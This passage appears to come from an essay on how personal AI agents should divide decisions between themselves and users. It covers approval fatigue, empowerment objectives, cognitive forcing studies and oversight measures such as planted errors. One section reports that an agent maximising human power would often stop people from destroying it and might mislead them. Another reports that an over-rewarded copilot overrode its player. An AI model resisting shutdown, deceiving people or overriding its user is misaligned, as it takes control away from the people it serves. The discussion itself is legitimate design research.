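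Programming is unusually easy to supervise because a programmer can run the code, compare it with the old version and undo the change. The parent can't test a holiday before taking it. Anthropic expects people to move more slowly from approving to monitoring in fields where checking the agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. But the parent's job is easier than the programmers' in one way, because she has less time to get used to clicking "yes". She plans a holiday once or twice a year and may see dozens of requests, not hundreds a day.

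### What dots and Muse ask their users to confirm

People who don't write software face the same problem with OpenAI's dots and with Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) reports that when a dot buys something, the user reviews the items and the total, selects a card and approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), every purchase requires such a check.

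For website sign-ins, by contrast, the user approves the use of a saved login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). This takes less of her attention, but she approves the visit without knowing everything the dot will do on the site. Other safeguards may still stop it when it tries to make a purchase.

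According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users decide what a dot may do on its own, can write custom rules for it, and can pause it at any time. A separate check also takes place before it acts. For apps connected to ChatGPT more generally, OpenAI's settings range from "Always ask" to letting ChatGPT read information, and sometimes do more, without asking. Sending a message, deleting a file, buying something or sharing sensitive information may still need extra review.

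Muse also checks with its user before it does anything sensitive, such as emailing someone or buying something, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*. Its users choose which services it connects to and what it may do in each, so it might be able to read their email but not send any. They can also see a record of its past and planned actions. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* adds that they can adjust how proactive it is. As with auto mode, a second system reduces the number of prompts. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that this system, Sentinel, allows an action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval.

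Nearly all these confirmations concern money, privacy or actions that are hard to undo. They are requests for approval or permission, and none exists because choosing might be good for the user. The only real choice the purchase screen leaves the parent is which card to pay with, and she probably cares more about which restaurant the food comes from. She could presumably write a custom rule telling her dot to let her pick the restaurants, but she would have to think of it herself.

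Techlicious, a consumer technology site, applies the evidence on approval fatigue to Muse and its competitors. It argues that people use these agents to avoid busywork, so they will tend to click through prompts that create more of it. The prompts may also be temporary, since Steele reports that OpenAI aims to give its agents more control over purchases eventually.

### An attention budget

Suppose the parent has 30 minutes to deal with everything the agent sends her about the holiday, and it sends 60 approval requests. If she splits the time equally, each request gets 30 seconds. That is plenty for approving a one-hour change to a car-hire pick-up. But three of the requests are serious, such as the $2,400 bank transfer for a holiday house, and each of those needs five minutes, ten times what it gets.

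The table compares this with three other arrangements. In one, the agent also leaves her five decisions that take two minutes each. In another, a second model or a standing permission handles 50 of the routine requests. The remaining one combines both changes. All the figures are invented.

| What the agent sends | Time spent choosing | Time for each approval | Share of the five minutes that a serious request gets |
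|---|---|---|---|
| 60 approvals | None | 30 seconds | 10% |
| 60 approvals and 5 choices | 10 minutes | 20 seconds | 7% |
| 10 approvals | None | 3 minutes | 60% |
| 10 approvals and 5 choices | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 40% |

Adding the five choices to the 60 approvals makes a bad arrangement worse. If there are only ten approvals, the parent can make the five choices and still spend four times as long on each serious request as she did at the start.

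If the agent marks the three serious requests, she can do better still. She can give them their full 15 minutes and spend ten on the choices, which leaves five for the other seven approvals, or about 43 seconds each. With 60 approvals and five choices, the same plan would leave about five seconds for each of the other 57. The software practitioners already try to sort requests this way, slowing down for deletions and skimming the rest. But a serious request can look routine; the bank transfer, for example, may look like any other deposit.

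Removing approvals carries a risk that the table doesn't show. If a second model missed serious requests as often as auto mode missed overreach (17%), and its mistakes were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of the three went ahead without the parent seeing it. But the alternative is a tired person who gives each request 30 seconds, and in Yan's experiment people approved most of the actions they should have stopped. The comparison with auto mode is rough, since auto mode checks whether a programmer authorised an action and isn't designed to detect a fraudulent landlord.

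The table also assumes that all the parent's time comes out of the same half hour. Choosing the birthday restaurant with her husband over breakfast may be part of the holiday, and may not tire her. The time matters more for a choice she finds tedious, or one she has to make while already working through the agent's messages.

A reserved decision can sometimes replace an approval. If the parent has already agreed to a price limit and picks one of three hotels, the agent can book it without asking for approval. She spends two minutes instead of 30 seconds, but answers one request instead of two. Current products may not allow this. ChatGPT Wallet, for example, requires a security check for every purchase, so she would still have to confirm the payment after picking the hotel.

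An agent should replace only the approvals that hardly anyone refuses, for actions the family could easily undo. Other approvals, such as those for large payments, should stay, because replacing them with a few pleasant choices would leave the family less safe.

Even then, the parent could use the time she saves for something else. In the example, making the five choices cuts the time for each approval from three minutes to two. This improves her supervision only if practice at making choices helps her check more effectively in two minutes than she otherwise would in three. Planning a drive might do that, but choosing restaurants almost certainly would not. The agency argument can hold even if the choices don't improve her supervision, but only if they are worth ten minutes of her evening.

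## Choosing which decisions to leave and how

An agent that left every small decision to its user would be useless, and one that left her a few at random would mostly waste her time. Premise 5 of the supervision argument requires that the benefits of leaving decisions to her outweigh the drawbacks, and whether they do depends on which decisions the agent leaves and how.

### Four grounds for leaving a decision

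A designer might leave a decision to the user because it expresses the user's values, exercises a skill she needs for supervising, is one she can undo, or resembles a consequential decision she may one day have to check. The table applies these grounds to five decisions on the family's trip, and its entries are judgments.

| Decision | Expresses her values? | Exercises a skill she needs? | Easy to undo? | Resembles a consequential case? |
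|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to hold the grandmother's birthday dinner | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Which airport car park to use | No | No | Yes | No |
| The route for a day's drive in the valley, from a map | A little | Yes | Yes, early in the day | Yes, the mountain pass |
| How to pay a $40 deposit on bicycles, after checking the shop | No | Yes | Depends on the method | Yes, the $2,400 bank transfer |
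| Whether to visit a brother she hasn't spoken to for years | Yes | No | No | It is one |

The agency argument again supports leaving her the decision about the birthday dinner, and the supervision argument supports leaving her those about the route and the deposit. A designer who considered only how easily a decision can be undone might leave her the one about the car park, which would not benefit her.

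A decision that is easy to undo is safe to leave to a user who may choose badly, but it is just as safe to leave to the agent. *ComBodied Agents* treats reversibility as a reason to delegate to the agent, and suggests that routine, low-risk, reversible tasks may justify delegating nearly everything. So a designer can decide against leaving a decision to the user because it is hard to undo, but needs a reason besides reversibility to leave one to them.

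If the agent chose which decisions to leave only by how much they reflect the user's values, it would pick some large ones. Visiting the brother reflects what the parent cares about more than any dinner does, but she couldn't easily take it back, and the usual rule that users keep large decisions already leaves it to her. People also care about different decisions. A parent who loves driving may care more about the coast road than the restaurant. The agent could guess this from her history, but it would do better to list the kinds of decision the trip involves and let her tick the ones she wants to make.

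A decision can resemble a consequential one and still be poor practice for it. If the agent has already confirmed that the bicycle shop is genuine, and the parent only picks between card and bank transfer, she doesn't practice the checking that the $2,400 payment would require. Resemblance also conflicts with low stakes, because the best practice for judging a mountain drive at dusk is judging another one, which is just as dangerous. The agent can partly avoid this by leaving her a smaller version of the problem, such as a valley road in daylight, where a bad estimate would delay the family by an hour. If Bainbridge was right that operators learn by seeing results, experiencing that delay is part of how she learns.

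### Empowerment

No designer can list every decision a general-purpose agent will meet. Some researchers have therefore tried to build the value of human choice into the agent's objective, using a measure called *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the information-theoretic capacity of the channel between a person's actions and later states of the world, or roughly how much she can affect what happens:

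*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*).

Here *s* is the current situation, *A* is her action or series of actions, and *S*′ is the situation afterwards. The mutual information *I* is the number of bits by which knowing her action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways she might spread her choices among her possible actions, so empowerment measures what she could do, regardless of what she usually does.

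Suppose the parent can tap "lake" or "old town", and the agent books whichever hotel she taps. If she is equally likely to tap either, there is one bit of uncertainty about the hotel before she taps and none after, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If the agent books the lake hotel whatever she taps, her empowerment is 0. If the booking site mixes up the two hotels one time in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after she taps, so her empowerment is about 0.53 bits. With *k* options that always work, empowerment is log₂ *k*, so four hotels would give her 2 bits.

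*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to machines that assist people. An assistant usually tries to infer what a person wants, and it can get in her way if it guesses wrong. In one example, a robot controls four doors and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that wrongly infers that she wants B opens only B. A robot that increases her empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because she wouldn't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

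They compared the two approaches in a simulation where heavy blocks trapped a person and a robot could move the blocks. When the robot considered only two possible goals and one was right, inferring the goal always worked, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When the robot's list of possible goals left out the true one or included every square, she reached her goal only about half the time, because the robot sometimes put a block on the square she wanted. With the empowerment robot, she always reached her goal but needed 4.8 steps.

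Twenty people then tried to land a simulated spacecraft with an AI copilot. They succeeded 33% of the time when the copilot's training included a bonus for a simplified version of empowerment, and 17% of the time without it. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. An AI travel agent with a similar objective might put off booking anything, because every booking rules out some alternatives.

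### Stopping where the user's choice matters

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies empowerment to language models that suggest code. The assistant should write the parts of a program that are easy to predict, because the programmer gains little influence over the result by typing them herself. It should stop when the next part is hard to predict, because she probably has a real decision to make there.

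To teach a model this, they took existing programs, picked a random point in each and had a language model estimate how likely the following text was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. Another AI model, standing in for a person, wrote the programs, so the method needed no human feedback.

An agent could write an itinerary the same way. Suppose it gives the coast road a probability of 90%, then lunch at the harbour 50%, the aquarium 30% and a particular fish restaurant 20%. Multiplying these in turn gives 0.9, 0.45, 0.135 and 0.027. With a threshold of one in sixteen (0.0625), as Ellis and colleagues used in their user study, the agent would plan the day as far as the aquarium and leave dinner to the parent.

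In that study, 18 people worked on a programming problem with two assistants for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. One assistant had the new training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to short suggestions.

| Measure | Trained to stop at decisions | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
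| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Some of the advantage may come from shorter suggestions. But in tests with a simulated programmer, the method also beat assistants that always stopped after a fixed length, so where the assistant stops seems to matter too. The study was small and used only two competition-style problems, which differ from most programming and even more from tasks like planning a holiday.

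The bigger problem for reserved decisions is that this assistant leaves the user only what it can't predict. If the family's records make the coast road a 95% likely choice, an agent trained this way would usually just take it. The agent would stop less often as models got better at predicting people. Ellis and colleagues did hide the problem each program was supposed to solve from the predicting model. A designer could similarly hide the family's history from the part of the agent that decides when to stop. The agent would stop more often, though not necessarily at the decisions the parent cares about.

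### Long-term human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective based on how many goals a person could achieve. In a simplified notation, her power is

*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)²,

where *V*(*g*) is the probability that she would achieve goal *g* if she had it, and the sum covers all the goals she might have. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options. If the parent can certainly get either of two hotel rooms, the sum is 2 and her power is 1 bit. If she instead chooses between two hotels that each assign one of two rooms by coin toss, she can aim for any of four rooms but has only a 50% chance of getting it. The sum is then 4 × ¼ = 1, and her power is 0.

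Their measure also allows for human error, so a longer menu isn't always better. Suppose the parent is five times as likely to pick the restaurant she wants as any one of the others. She would pick it five times in six from a list of two, five in eight from a list of four, and five in 44 from a list of forty. Her power would be about 0.47 bits with two restaurants, 0.64 with four and −0.95 with forty, where a negative number means she has very little control. A list of four gives her the most power. An agent that maximised ordinary empowerment would instead offer as many restaurants as it could.

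The objective covers everyone the agent affects. Heitzig and Potham designed it so that an agent can't justify taking away one person's last two-way choice by giving more options to someone who already has a choice. Without a rule like this, an agent that served only the parent on a family trip might leave the grandmother with no say. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports from simulations that disempowering bystanders is a general consequence of training an assistant to serve one user in a shared space.

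The proposal is mostly theoretical. In the one simulated test, a robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Some of the predicted behaviour is worrying. The agent would generally let people pause it but would often stop them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. It might also mislead people about each other's behaviour if that helped them achieve their goals.

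The objective doesn't by itself discourage dependence either. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) suggest making the agent assume it might someday start acting at random, or even against people's interests. An agent that planned for this would have a reason to make sure the parent could still read a map.

### Whether having options is the same as choosing

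If an agent books the whole holiday but lets the parent change any booking for free, she can still bring about almost any outcome she could have chosen herself. Her empowerment is therefore high, even if she makes no choices all week. According to the agency argument, choosing has value in itself, which these measures leave out. She also gets no practice at supervising from options she never uses.

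Someone might reply that people are entitled to have options but don't have to use them. A parent who could change any booking is in charge of her holiday, even if she never changes one. This is a good reason not to force choices on her, but it also means that an agent could score well on empowerment without ever leaving a decision to its user.

These measures also can't distinguish a choice that matters to the parent from one that doesn't. Heitzig and Potham require that a person's power depend only on how achievable her goals are, whatever those goals are, so a choice between two car parks counts as much as a choice between two birthday restaurants. They suggest that a designer could weight goals by how likely the person is to have them, but the agent would then have to estimate what she wants, which they had hoped to avoid. Empowerment is therefore more useful for stopping agents from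 closing off people's options than for choosing which decisions to leave to them.

### Forms a reserved decision can take

The agent can ask the user to decide before she sees its view. The parent plans the valley drive, and the agent then shows her its route and time estimate. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment and recommend it because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see. She can also learn from any differences between the two routes. But she and the agent both have to plan the drive, and she may feel that the agent is testing her.

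Alternatively, the user can choose when to see the agent's suggestion. The agent has a route ready but shows it only if she taps a button. This interferes with her very little, and she can tap immediately when she is tired. But if she always taps immediately, she has handed the decision to the agent.

Scheduling some work without the agent gives the parent the most practice. She might plan every third day's drive by herself, including finding out which roads exist and when the ferry runs. This approach also takes the most time, and she will sometimes miss something the agent would have found.

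Choosing from a short list takes the least time. The agent finds four restaurants and the parent picks one. This suits the birthday dinner, but deciding before the agent does, or working without it, should do more to improve her supervision of the agent.

### What happens when people have to think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested two of these forms. The researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some had no help. Others immediately saw suggestions and explanations from a simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The rest had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers call these three designs *cognitive forcing functions*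 because they are meant to make people stop and think.

| Measure | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

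Cognitive forcing made people much better at catching the AI's errors, though still far worse than people who had never seen its suggestions. Their overall results didn't improve. The three designs did about equally well, so making people decide first had no detectable advantage over giving them a button to show the AI's suggestion.

The evidence for the common claim that people dislike cognitive forcing is mixed. People found it more complex, but the difference in how much they wanted to use the system could have been due to chance, and they clearly preferred it to having no AI. But across all the designs, people tended to like and trust the AI less when they did better at catching its errors, so user ratings would be a poor guide here too.

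The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking became significantly better at both finding the ingredient to replace and choosing its replacement, while others improved significantly only at finding the ingredient. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a similar pattern among 1,000 students using ChatGPT.

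Later studies have tested related designs, with mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some people answered questions about what the plan assumed, some answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed, some answered both kinds, and some answered none. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental load, and asking both kinds did not help further. In interviews, though, people thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful.

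*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found in two studies, with 264 and 210 people, that people were less likely to rely on wrong suggestions when they were given only part of an explanation. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Who Does What?* says forcing may even worsen automation bias in some settings, and also mentions alert fatigue among doctors.

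These experiments measured how well people checked an AI's suggestion at the time, so they don't show whether deciding first makes someone a better supervisor later. They do suggest an alternative that takes less effort than reserving decisions for the user. The agent could still plan the trip, but ask the parent what the itinerary assumes before she approves it. She might notice that all of Thursday's plans depend on the coast road being open.

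### Training, drills and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues list ways to keep people capable of overseeing agents. Several resemble reserved decisions, such as pre-commitment and regular work without AI. The table gives some of the others.

| Kind of measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction at the moment of decision | Asking what evidence would change the user's mind |
| Deciding what needs review | Reviewing related actions together; leaving routine checks to software |
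| Monitoring the overseer | Tracking whether reviews get shorter as the work gets harder; planting errors |
| Training | Lessons on the errors agents make and on noticing one's own fatigue |
| Workload | Enforced breaks; rotating people between tasks |
| Role design | Choosing overseers who know the work and don't gain from approving it |

The inventory combines earlier research with some new proposals and has not been tested as a programme. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several measures together. They warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that people may change how they work to score well on the measures. Much of the inventory suits organisations better than families, because parents don't work in shifts and can't hand over to the next one.

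She could still use planted errors. The agent might add a forty-minute flight connection to a draft itinerary, see whether she notices, and tell her about it before booking anything. This would let her practice catching the agent's mistakes, which is the task she needs to do well. It also fits the finding by Manzey and colleagues that seeing an aid fail affects people more than seeing it work. She would have to agree to such tests beforehand. She might also become careless because she expects the agent to point out whatever she misses, but it can't do that for its real errors.

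Training would be better for rare dangers that follow a pattern. Half an hour learning about payment fraud would probably prepare the parent for the $2,400 transfer better than a year of paying small deposits. She could practise a mountain drive in a drill on an imaginary trip, without putting anyone at risk, but few people would do such drills in their free time.

Reserved decisions have two advantages over drills. They are part of something she is already doing, and they can teach her about the actual trip, though a short briefing each morning might do that too.

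### A monthly calculation

Suppose the parent uses the agent all year, for bills and appointments as well as travel, and it leaves her ten decisions a month. They take her 20 minutes in total, which costs $10 if her time is worth $30 an hour. Her choices are also worse than the agent's would have been, by $2 altogether, so the policy costs her $12 a month. The figures in this example are invented.

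The benefit is that she catches more of the agent's serious errors. The net gain is

*p* × (*d*₁ − *d*₀) × *H* − *C*,

where *p* is the chance of a serious error in a given month, *d*₀ and *d*₁ are her chances of catching it without and with the policy, *H* is the harm she would prevent and *C* is the cost. Suppose a serious error does $5,000 worth of harm, and the ten decisions raise her chance of catching it from 0.3 to 0.5. If there is a 2% chance of such an error each month, the benefit is 0.02 × 0.2 × $5,000 = $20, and she comes out $8 ahead. If the chance is 0.5%, the benefit is only $5 and she loses $7, so the policy fails on supervision grounds. It breaks even at 1.2%, or about one serious error every seven years.

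The assumed increase from 0.3 to 0.5 is generous. Detection rose by more than that in the engine-gauge experiment, but only after people had done the monitored task itself by hand, and most small decisions are much less like the errors the parent needs to catch. If making the ten decisions raised her chance of catching an error only to 0.4, the policy would lose money even with the higher error rate.

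Premise 5 also requires that no cheaper means does as well. The table compares the ten decisions with two alternatives and a combination.

| Monthly policy | Cost | Chance of catching a serious error | Net gain if *p* = 2% | Net gain if *p* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten mixed decisions | $12.00 | 0.50 | $8.00 | −$7.00 |
| Two decisions chosen because they resemble serious cases | $6.00 | 0.45 | $9.00 | −$2.25 |
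| One planted error, taking three minutes | $1.50 | 0.40 | $8.50 | $1.00 |
| One planted error and ten mixed decisions | $13.50 | 0.50 | $6.50 | −$8.50 |

The planted error has half the effect of the ten decisions, but it costs so much less that the parent does slightly better with it. Adding the ten decisions as well makes her worse off, even at the higher error rate, because they cost another $12 and prevent only another $10 of expected harm. So reserved decisions can be better than doing nothing and still fail premise 5. Different invented figures would give a different ranking, and nobody has measured the real ones for everyday agents.

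The calculation leaves out false alarms and any attention that users divert from approvals to making choices. A serious error may also hurt other people, though, which would raise *H*.

It also gives no value to choosing for its own sake. With the lower error rate, making the ten decisions herself leaves her $7 worse off, or 70 cents per decision, so it would still be worthwhile if she valued making each choice at more than 70 cents on average. Choosing the birthday restaurant could easily be worth that much to her, but choosing the airport car park almost certainly isn't.
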